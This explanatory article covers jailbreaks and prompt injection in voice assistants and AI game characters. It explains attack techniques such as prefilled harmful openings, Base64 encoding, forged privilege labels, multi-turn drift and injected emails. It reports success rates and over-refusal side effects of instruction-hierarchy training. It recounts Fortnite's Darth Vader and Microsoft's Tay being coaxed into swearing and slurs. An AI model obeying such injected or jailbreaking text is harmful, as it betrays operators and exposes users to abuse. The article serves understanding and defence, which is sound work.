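# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in voice assistants and AI characters

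## How a talking product is built on a language model

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are two ways of getting a language model to act against the wishes of the people who deploy it or use it. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Most people first used these models as chatbots on a screen, but companies have since built them into products that talk, such as household assistants, game characters, toys and order-taking systems. In 2025 Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of its assistant that runs on models from Anthropic and Amazon's own Nova models, and which Amazon now includes in every Prime subscription, according to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (Bhatia, 2026) reported that Apple is using Gemini-powered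 models for its new Siri. Epic Games gives players who build their own worlds in the online game Fortnite a tool for making characters that hold unscripted spoken conversations.

The company that deploys such a product and writes its standing instructions is called the operator. The product speaks on the operator's behalf, but nobody at the company reads what it says beforehand.

### From the microphone to the voice

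In a conference talk, Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, and the engineer Luu Tran explained how Alexa+ handles one of Rupanagudi's requests (machine-made transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Someone comes by to feed his dog, Daisy, while he is at work, and he asked Alexa+ to let him know if nobody had fed her by noon. As soon as the speaker detects the word "Alexa", the system looks up the device, its time zone and the owner's account, so that this information is ready when he finishes speaking.

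The sound then has to become something a language model can process. In a chained design, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. An audio-language model takes in the sound directly, without a transcript, and some of these models also produce the speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers both designs, along with a hybrid in which one model listens and talks at the same time while another does the reasoning. Fortnite's characters also mix the two designs. One model turns the player's voice into a written reply, and a separate service reads it aloud. The choice affects safety because a chain lets the developer check the transcript before the text model answers and hold back the voice until an answer is approved. A single sound-to-sound model removes the text stage where the developer could make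 these checks.

In every design, the operator places a system prompt before the user's question. This is a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Much of it stays the same from one request to the next. In Kazuya's transcript, Tran lists the assistant's identity, what customers are likely to ask for, and the available tools as parts that do not change. The system prompt may also describe a persona, the character that the model should play. Alexa+ owners can choose among four styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, which Amazon promises will change the assistant's tone but not its abilities. Fortnite builders write the whole character themselves. One example from Epic Games is a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner. The company advises builders to state the character's identity and values clearly, supply catchphrases, and repeat the most important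 facts. It also suggests constraints, such as a limit of ten words per reply. Such a limit is an instruction in the prompt and does not itself prevent the model from producing a longer reply.

After the standing instructions, the prompt contains facts about the household or the game, then the conversation so far, then the newest request. The model processes all of it as tokens, numbered fragments that are often a word or part of a word, and writes its answer by predicting one token after another. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can process at once. A model by itself doesn't remember earlier exchanges, so the software around it must resend them, or a summary of them, with each new request. Adding to the prompt can reduce accuracy, as Amazon's engineers found when they kept adding worked examples to fix individual bugs. Listing the lamps in the house helped the model handle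 "turn on the lights" but made it worse at handling "play some music".

The operator's rules, the persona, the user's words and perhaps a stranger's email all end up in one sequence of tokens. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in their prompt injection survey *SoK*, attribute both the power and the weakness of these systems to this design, since any run of tokens in the context window can in principle influence what the model does next.

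The model can also respond with a tool call instead of a spoken sentence. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that another program carries out. For Daisy's lunch, the model first had to choose an "expert", Amazon's term for a bundle of software and instructions for one kind of task. The notification, reminder and calendar experts all looked plausible. The model then had to choose a function within that expert and specify when to check, how often, whom to notify and with what message. According to Tran in Kazuya's transcript, a wrong choice of expert is very hard to correct later. Game characters can act in a similar way. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a player who must reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy of entering a tournament. If the player succeeds, the game opens the city gates. Here the builder wants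 players to be able to persuade the character, but not of everything.

An operator can add a filter, a separate check that blocks what goes into the model or what comes out of it. Amazon's team put checks on both sides and also told the model in its prompt to behave safely, in case one of these safeguards failed. The filters and the model together have to finish within the second or two that a person will wait for a spoken answer. During development, Amazon's engineers had the model reason in writing before it answered, but they switched this off for customers because generating the tokens took far too long.

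### Authored lines and generated ones

For most of its history, Alexa worked differently. An outside developer who wanted to add an ability, called a skill, had to write down in advance what people might ask. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* describes the method, which developers can still use. The developer lists up to 250 intents, the actions the skill can perform, and gives each one sample phrases with gaps called slots. In Amazon's example, a user asks for a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday. Alexa matches the request to an intent named PlanMyTrip, puts the cities and the date into three slots, and sends the result to the developer's program, which returns text for Alexa to speak. If the user forgets the date, Alexa asks for it with a question the developer wrote.

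Game characters traditionally relied on a dialogue tree, in which the player picks one of a few lines and each line leads to a prewritten answer and new choices. People also wrote Alexa's small talk. By 2017 more than a million people had proposed marriage to Alexa. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* describes how staff wrote the humorous but firm refusals, while a team of comedy writers filled a database with jokes.

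This design was tiresome to use because developers had to anticipate exact phrases and users had to remember formulas such as "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]", according to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025). A language model removes most of that burden. The same article describes a shopper who wants "some rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17", refines the search in follow-up remarks and then buys. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* found that follow-up questions worked reliably and that one sentence could contain several commands for the house. People also seem to use the product more. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Alexa, reports that the same customers listened to 25% more music after moving to Alexa+, though that is the company's own figure.

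Replacing the script with a language model meant losing the list of everything the product could say, which somebody could, at least in principle, have read in full. Amazon's *Voice Interface and User Experience Testing for a Custom Skill* describes part of this review, in which a certification team checks that a skill's intents, sample phrases and slot values are correct and complete before the skill goes public. A scripted skill that repeated slot values aloud might still have spoken an odd word that a mischievous user had got into a slot. Otherwise, the worst a user could get from the product was the wrong scripted line.

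No team can read through a language model's possible replies in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis calculate how many texts an attacker could write. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k sequences of length k, so a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 100,000^50 = 10^250 sequences of fifty tokens. The same calculation applies to a fifty-token reply, which is two or three spoken sentences. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that a trained model would almost never produce, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to inspect. An operator can therefore only test a sample of conversations and hope that the public's will resemble them.

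When Amazon launched Alexa+, it warned that language models can be unpredictable and often answer the same question differently. Some of this variety is deliberate. Tran said that the system became more robotic as engineers made it more dependable, so they restored some of the randomness. "Turn on the lights" should have the same result every time, but someone who tells Alexa "I'm bored" should not hear the same suggestion each evening. Amazon also still uses older methods, with smaller purpose-built models handling simple commands such as "Alexa, stop," which hardly need a language model. An operator can therefore keep part of a product predictable, but it cannot script the open conversation that is the product's selling point.

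### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is input that gets the model to say or do something its developer or operator has forbidden. The attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads or hears, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the same distinction and stresses that the attacker is neither the user nor the AI. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections.

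A player who keeps talking to a game character until it swears, which the operator's instructions forbid, has jailbroken it. No one outside the conversation is involved, and the player gets what he wanted while the operator is harmed.

In a prompt injection attack on a user, a stranger might send the user a message containing an instruction for the assistant to open a window blind. The user asks only to hear the message, but the assistant also opens the blind.

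The harder case is a user who copies an article into the assistant's app and asks for a summary, unaware that the article contains a hostile instruction. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is any outside data, such as web pages or the results of tool calls. A well-behaved model follows s and u and treats d purely as content. The hostile instruction arrives in u, so classifying it by channel would attribute it to the user, but it is a prompt injection because a stranger wrote it. The authority table that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from several vendors' documents supports this reading because it gives no authority to text quoted inside a user's message, just as it gives none to a web page. They caution that the table is a summary and not a standard. If the user had known what the article contained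 and pasted it in for that reason, the same text would be a jailbreak, and the operator's logs could look identical.

Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. He draws the line differently, calling an attack prompt injection when an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else, and reserving "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety measures built into the model itself. By that test the swearing character is a case of prompt injection, because the player's words are added to the operator's prompt and override it. Damianakis and Psounis would agree, and they call attacks that come through the user's message direct injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by OWASP, an organisation that lists software security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection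 and says that a user may commit a direct injection by accident.

Willison's test usefully identifies the flaw in the software, but it divides a single conversation with a talking character into two kinds of attack. A player who coaxes out a mild oath has broken only the operator's rule. If the player then coaxes out a racial slur, they have probably also overcome the model's own training, though neither the player nor the operator would notice when one attack became the other. Classifying attacks by who the attacker is keeps the whole conversation in one category. It also helps in choosing a remedy. Asking the user to confirm an action would usually stop an injection, because the victim would refuse, but it does nothing against a jailbreaker.

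### A product that anyone can talk to

Much of this also applies to an office chatbot, but an employer knows who its users are, while a smart speaker in a kitchen answers whoever is in the room. Mint's reviewer was pleased that Alexa+ understood his nine-year-old son and his 70-year-old mother about equally well, but the operator has to write one set of instructions that suits both. A restaurant's ordering system may not have customer accounts that the operator could suspend. Games can apply controls to individual users more easily because players log in. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a setting that lets parents allow a child to talk to AI characters.

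Players can also record what they hear. Epic does not store players' audio, and it receives a text log of a conversation only if a player reports the character. A player's screen capture may therefore be the only recording of an incident, and a ten-second clip of a character swearing does not show the long coaxing that came before.

The voice adds to the operator's difficulties. People who proposed marriage to Alexa were treating it as a person, if only in fun, and operators encourage this when they give an assistant a personality. A game character may already have a personality that the public has known for decades. Fortnite let players question a Darth Vader whose answers came from a language model. LevelUp's *Fortnite Unveils Tool to Create Chatbot NPCs Powered by AI* described his voice as uncannily close to that of the late James Earl Jones.

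## Why a language model can be talked out of its instructions

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which the surrounding software puts special markers before the system prompt, the user's message and the result of each tool call. The model learns in training what the markers mean. But the markers are themselves just tokens, and no separate mechanism makes the model follow text after one marker and disregard text after another.

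An ordinary operating system is stricter than a language model. It checks whether a program has permission to open a file, and a program without permission can't get the file by changing how it makes the request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared a language model to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers.

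Models tend to favour the operator, partly because developers train them to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data has the same effect, since the replies in recorded conversations almost always follow the system prompt and a model learns to imitate them. Attackers can exploit this tendency by forging a privileged label, which gives their text more influence on the model. The paper cites an attack called ChatInject that does this in the output of tools. A voice assistant's software therefore has to label a stranger's message correctly every time.

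A learned priority is also a matter of degree, so a model might follow an operator's rule in 999 conversations and break it in the next because of an odd turn of phrase. Programmers can usually fix a fault in an operating system by finding and correcting the faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line to correct.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a restaurant's website looks up past orders by customer name, and a careless programmer has built the query by pasting whatever the customer types into the middle of a command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the command, perhaps to return everybody's orders. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends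 the database a command with a gap in it and sends the customer's entry separately. The database then treats the entry only as a value to search for, even if it contains SQL.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He points out that a database engine processes commands and stored values differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give less weight to outside text or by marking that text as data, but neither method creates a boundary between instructions and data inside the model. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent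 SQL injection.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. A home assistant that is allowed to open the blinds and also reads out messages from strangers fits the description well. Programmers can repair most confused deputies, but David C believes they cannot fully repair a language model. He advises developers to design the system to limit what the model can do, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

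"Worse" here refers to how fully developers can fix the problem, not how much harm it does. An SQL injection that exposes a customer database does more harm than a prompt injection that makes a toy swear. The argument also doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, since a model could lack any firm boundary and still resist nearly all of them.

Two weeks later OpenAI came to a similar view of Atlas, its web browser in which a model can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained another language model to attack the browser. The attacking model proposed an injection, saw in a simulator how the browser's model reasoned and acted, and revised the injection over several rounds. In one demonstration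 the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the browser to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the browser's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It expects repeating this process to make attacks steadily more expensive, though it published no success rates from before or after the update. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

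OpenAI's statement is about a product that reads arbitrary web pages. A game character that hears only the player isn't exposed to text from third parties, but it still depends on learned priorities, which a jailbreak attacks directly.

### Why safety training gives way

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages, first to continue text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of them for safety. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why the refusals fail, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later research builds on these ideas.

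Objectives compete when a request sets the model's tendency to follow instructions, or to continue text plausibly, against its tendency to refuse. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction to a harmful request, telling the model how to begin its reply. If the model complies, it produces an opening that is hardly ever followed by a refusal in ordinary text, so it goes on to answer. Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests without the added instruction, 22% when the attack prescribed an enthusiastic opening, and 6% when the prescribed opening was just "Hello!". The enthusiasm therefore seems to matter, although with 32 requests the difference between 22% and 6% is only five answers.

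Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand a kind of text that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that a safety mechanism has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

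Combinations of simple attacks worked much better than any single attack. The best combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Both models are now out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The explanations were less certain than the results because Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training data and had to infer what it left out.

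Later researchers have kept the two explanations and tried to refine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both explanations as hypotheses. It says that researchers don't yet understand well enough why particular attacks succeed, and it refines the original account by examining which domains of language a model's training covered.

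The 2023 experiments on role play and style had awkward results for companies that sell characters. A popular role-play script got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to answer none, apparently because Anthropic had trained its model to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same kind of script. That mistake is a bigger problem for a game character, which has to role-play, than for an office assistant. Another attack, which only restricted the model to short words, raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to 22% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 25% on Claude. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse in a professional tone, which the restriction ruled out. Operators also prescribe a tone when they write a persona. Wei and colleagues did not measure whether a harmless persona weakens refusals in the same way, but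 it is worth testing.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". That version had already learned from ordinary text that people who open with such an apology rarely go on to give instructions.

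Safety training can exploit this as a shortcut. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole reply is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The model will then pass a test in which people simply ask it harmful questions, but if anything gets it past h₁, the second factor may be as high as before. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models token by token and found that they differed most in the opening tokens. Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. Human trainers don't write replies that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

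The researchers then wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the trained model continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after forty. Some companies let developers start a model's reply this way, but a child talking to a toy can't. The child could ask again, though. Sampling replies under varied randomness settings, with no special wording in the request, succeeded on 54.9% of the same requests. The user of a speaker can't choose those settings as the attackers did, but operators such as Amazon deliberately keep some randomness in their products.

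As a remedy, Qi and colleagues gave the model extra training with 256 harmful requests, often placing the start of a harmful answer before the refusal it was meant to learn. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. An attack that adds a string of characters, found by computer search, to the end of the request still worked 19.0% of the time on one standard set of requests, down from 65.6%. The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model instead of 51.8%.

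Operators can also undo safety training by accident. A company that wants a distinctive character may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on sample dialogue. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless collection of chat summaries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate was only 3.2% when they used a method that limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data hardly changed the rate for Google's Gemma model. Because the effect varies, an operator has to retest a model after fine-tuning it.

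More recent studies suggest that shallow refusals result from particular training methods and that developers can improve on those methods. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful content more clearly as a reply goes on, apparently even while the model continues the harmful reply. Researchers can read this signal by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with models trained by a standard method. The paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed an unsafe reply rose from 3.3 at the 20th token to 9.0 at the 100th.

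### A well-behaved speaker and an ill-behaved one

Better training makes jailbreaks rarer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that it can't rule them out so long as any tendency to the forbidden behaviour remains. They describe the model as a mixture of two speakers, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. At the start of a conversation the ill-behaved speaker has a small weight a, so the probability of any text is

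P(text) = a × P₋(text) + (1 − a) × P₊(text),

where P₋ is the probability that the ill-behaved speaker would produce the text and P₊ the probability that the well-behaved one would. The weight a is fixed, but the conversation changes how much each speaker contributes to the next reply. Text that the ill-behaved speaker would be more likely to produce counts as evidence for him, exactly as in Bayes' rule:

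odds after the text = a / (1 − a) × P₋(text) / P₊(text).

Suppose a is one in a million and each of the user's turns is four times as likely to come from the ill-behaved speaker as from the well-behaved one. Each turn then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved speaker by 4. After five turns the odds are still only about 1 to 1,000, and a tester who stopped there would probably see nothing wrong. After eight turns they are about 1 to 15. After ten they have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes them about even, and after twelve they are roughly 17 to 1.

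Extra safety training lengthens the attack only slightly in this example. If it makes the ill-behaved speaker a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only five more turns, because 4⁵ is about a thousand. In the general result of Wolf and colleagues, the length of text that guarantees misbehaviour likewise grows with the logarithm of 1/a. Other defences also delay misbehaviour without preventing it. A system prompt that urges good behaviour lengthens the necessary attack in proportion to the prompt's length. Generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved adds an amount proportional to log n, so with the numbers above, the attacker would need three or four more turns if the system chose among a hundred replies.

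The model's replies are also part of the text, and a polite refusal is evidence that the speaker is well behaved. Suppose each of the attacker's messages quadruples the odds that the speaker is badly behaved. If each refusal then halved those odds, a full exchange would only double them, and the attacker would need twenty turns. He would make no progress at all if each refusal divided them by four. The theorem about conversations therefore assumes that the user can write enough in each turn to outweigh the model's reply. In theory, an operator could frustrate the attack by limiting how much a user can say.

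#### Do real models fit the description?

Almost any probability distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture formula assumes very little. The conclusion rests on stronger assumptions:

- The ill-behaved speaker has to stay bad, on average, after any prompt whatever.
- He has to remain distinguishable from the well-behaved speaker, so that each further sentence keeps adding evidence.
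- Every sentence has a definite score for how good or bad it is.
- The model doesn't change during the conversation, and nothing outside it steps in.

The theorem also builds its attack from sentences that the ill-behaved speaker would produce, and a real attacker has no direct access to him.

Wolf and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 2 13B chat, another of Meta's open models. Nobody can extract the two speakers from a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable in place of the badly behaved speaker and the unaltered model in place of the well-behaved one. When they fed the unaltered model sentences written by the disagreeable copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's, and it began to misbehave after about three sentences. A standard prompt urging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

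Wolf and colleagues' estimates differ greatly from the numbers in the example. They put the natural logarithm of 1/a at between 18 and 30, which makes the ill-behaved speaker anything from one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, much rarer than the example's one in a million. But each sentence multiplied the speaker's odds by at least 150 or so, so the speaker took over in far fewer than the example's ten turns. In a model without safety training, the estimated evidence per sentence was about five times smaller on the logarithmic scale. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes the ill-behaved speaker rarer but easier to bring out.

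The experiment shows that a real model can drift in the way the theory predicts, but not that every model must. The disagreeable copy is a different model, and it may not resemble anything inside the original. The theorem also assumes that a model contains a speaker who stays bad whatever anyone says to him. The experiment did not establish this, and it is the assumption that newer training methods make most doubtful. Qi and colleagues tried recovery training, which teaches a model to return to good behavior after it has begun to misbehave. A speaker who often does this is not ill-behaved in the sense that the theorem requires. A speaker who never does may survive the training at a much smaller weight, and 2.8% of the attacks still succeeded, but nobody has shown that such a speaker must survive. The theorem is best read as a reason to distrust any promise that a model will never break character,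 and as an explanation of how a long conversation can succeed where a short one fails, but it can't predict how many turns a given product will withstand.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize some instructions over others, since the architecture doesn't do this itself. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI taught GPT-3.5 Turbo an order of authority in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from web pages and tools. The model was still supposed to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the purpose of the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for a dollar.

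To train the model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with higher-ranking ones, Wallace and colleagues split compound tasks, such as writing a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to answer as if the whole task had come from the operator. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They produced the hostile examples with other language models, including one they rewarded for confusing its target.

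The model that Wallace and colleagues trained to follow the hierarchy did better than a comparison model on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt helped much less. So a model can learn the order of priority as a general habit, and training it to do so is useful even if it has no built-in boundary. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to work on their models.

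The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and harmless questions about its own instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI project that built a new training dataset for the hierarchy, list excessive refusal as one of the shortcuts that models learn. They add that conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and that a model may fail because it misunderstood an instruction, not because it ranked it wrongly. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents the dataset as a way to strengthen resistance to prompt injection and make models easier to steer with safety rules. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of higher-ranked rules more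 heavily. This could help an operator whose character has some rules that it must never break and others, such as being polite, that matter less.

Game characters make the ranking harder to define. Wallace and colleagues count a request as conflicting if it is off topic, such as a physics question to the car dealer's bot. But players expect a character to talk about whatever they bring up.

### What the success rates leave out

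An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works once in a hundred tries on average and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on 32 requests to GPT-4, no single attack worked on more than 94% of the requests, but at least one attack worked on each request. Popular products also attract many attempts. A character that fails in one conversation out of 10,000 and holds 100,000 conversations a day will fail about ten times a day, and a user needs to record only one of those failures to expose the problem.

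Most of the figures also measure the wrong kind of failure for a persona. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests for help with seriously harmful activities, and a separate model, GPT-4, judged whether the replies were harmful. A mild insult in the voice of a beloved character could cause an operator serious trouble, but such a judge would have no reason to count it. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 a system prompt that told it only to be a helpful assistant, so there was no character to break. They left the effect of longer conversations as an open question.

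One test that Wallace and colleagues used gives the model the persona of a talkative monkey who cares only about sport climbing. The attacker tries to make the monkey say "Access Granted". The comparison model said it, while the model trained on the hierarchy replied, "I just want to talk about sport climbing." But the scoring only checks whether the model says the forbidden phrase, so a model that avoided the phrase but swore at the attacker would still have received full marks.

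Wallace and colleagues trained and tested only on text and left audio for later work. The written hierarchy they used for comparison ranks instructions in audio below the user's messages. This is sensible when the audio is a file someone attached, but in a product with an audio-language model, the user's own request also arrives as audio, along with sound from the television and anyone else in the room.

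## Jailbreaking a character: Darth Vader in Fortnite and what followed

Giving a model a persona adds instructions that can conflict with its safety rules. An assistant can refuse a request with a stock phrase, but a game character that did so would spoil the illusion. The model has to improvise a refusal that sounds like the character and responds to what the player said, even though this is when the operator most wants its output to be predictable.

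Players expect threats and contempt from a villain, so the operator can't just tell the model to be polite. The operator has to allow some cruelty and forbid the rest, and the model has to apply that distinction to each new sentence. Darth Vader, the masked villain of the Star Wars films, is in character when he promises to crush a rival squad, but taking the same tone about a player's religion would cause a scandal for the operator.

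Characters are also more likely to use a word that the player has just used. Much of the fun depends on this, because a character that picks up an odd remark seems to be listening. The operator wants the character to repeat a player's joke about a costume, but the same tendency can also lead it to repeat a player's swear word, which the operator doesn't want.

Games also supply an audience. A streamer who gets Vader to swear has a clip that thousands of people may share, whereas a screenshot of an office chatbot swearing might only be shown to colleagues. Wutz (2025), in *Predictably, Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader is already swearing*, described players as more or less competing to get the most heinous line out of him. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* pointed out that the testing might also be effective marketing, so some failures may not hurt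 the operator.

### Tay, the earlier case

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter and some messaging services. Within a day users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Many of the worst posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which it published under its own name.

Microsoft had also promoted Tay as a chatbot that became smarter the more people talked to it, so some of its language may have come from earlier conversations with other users. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not describe it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Tay's language was learned and how much was just repeated.

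The Vader who appeared in Fortnite nine years later echoed people by a different mechanism. The model composed a new sentence each time, which sometimes included the player's word, and he had no known command for repeating text. There is also no sign that he learned from players, since Disney stated that Epic Games kept neither the audio nor the transcripts of these conversations. Wutz's joke that the internet was corrupting a young and impressionable AI therefore describes Tay better than Vader. A jailbreak affected Vader only in the conversation in which it happened, but anyone who saw the clip could try the same trick on their own Vader.

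### What happened on 16 May 2025

In Fortnite's best-known mode, squads fight on an island until only one is left. Epic Games and Disney placed Vader on the island as an opponent. A squad that defeated him could recruit him, and its members could then take turns talking to him. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones had died the year before, and his family had approved the project. Epic's account does not mention Respeecher, a firm that recreated Jones's younger voice for a television series in 2022, and Disney's announcement named no voice supplier.

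According to VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite*, the software also gave the model facts about the match, including the squad members' names and weapons, the distance of the storm, nearby loot, and descriptions of players' outfits. Vader could therefore remark on an outfit without anyone mentioning it.

People who had searched the game's files soon posted what appeared to be Vader's instructions. Epic told Game File that its team had built "system instructions and filters" for the character, which is consistent with the posted text but doesn't prove it is genuine. In VideoGamer's copy, Vader must never use romantic or sexual language or discuss real-world politics, religion or war. He must identify himself only as Darth Vader and never as a human. If a player expresses sadness or doubt, Vader must direct them to professional help and not call them weak. He must avoid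 "prompt extraction & injection", though this rule is part of the same prompt that such attacks try to override. He must never say or repeat an offensive word, phrase or place name. The mention of place names suggests that Epic had considered innocent words with a rude second meaning.

Some of these instructions worked. According to VideoGamer, when a player raised mental health, Vader replied "You are valued, Trooper" and recommended a professional, following the rule while staying in character. But because of the leak, players trying to make him break his rules could read much of what he was not supposed to say.

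PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025) gives the clearest timeline, in US Eastern time. The update went live at 7:00 a.m. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit asking Vader a question about food that included swear words. He repeated her words, including "fuck", and added that "such vulgarity does not become you". The rebuke suited the character, but he could have delivered it without quoting her. Fox News also reported that players got Vader to swear by having him repeat their own profanity.

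About forty minutes later another clip showed him saying a homophobic slur. According to PC Gamer, the player seems to have asked about British slang for cigarettes, and Vader spoke of a "lexicon of carcinogens" before he reached the word. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) left open how the players had done it and whether somebody had edited the clip. Epic's reply largely confirmed that the clip was genuine. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reproduces the post, in which the official Fortnite account said that "Darth Vader was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens' in this context". Epic added that it had changed the character so that he should not respond that way again.

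This was a hotfix, a correction that a company releases without waiting for the next scheduled update. Epic released at least one other, for the swearing. GamesRadar+ reports that Epic told a Kotaku reporter it had pushed that hotfix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". Its public announcement came at 11:19, nearly three hours after the first clip was circulating. Wutz first published at 10:29 and still didn't know how Epic would react. Epic could have fixed the character within half an hour and announced it later, but the 30-minute figure is the company's own.

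Kotaku reported that Epic quickly removed expletives from Vader's vocabulary, and that players then gradually got past his safeguards in other ways until he produced slurs. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* also found that Epic fixed individual slips quickly but had trouble getting ahead of the players.

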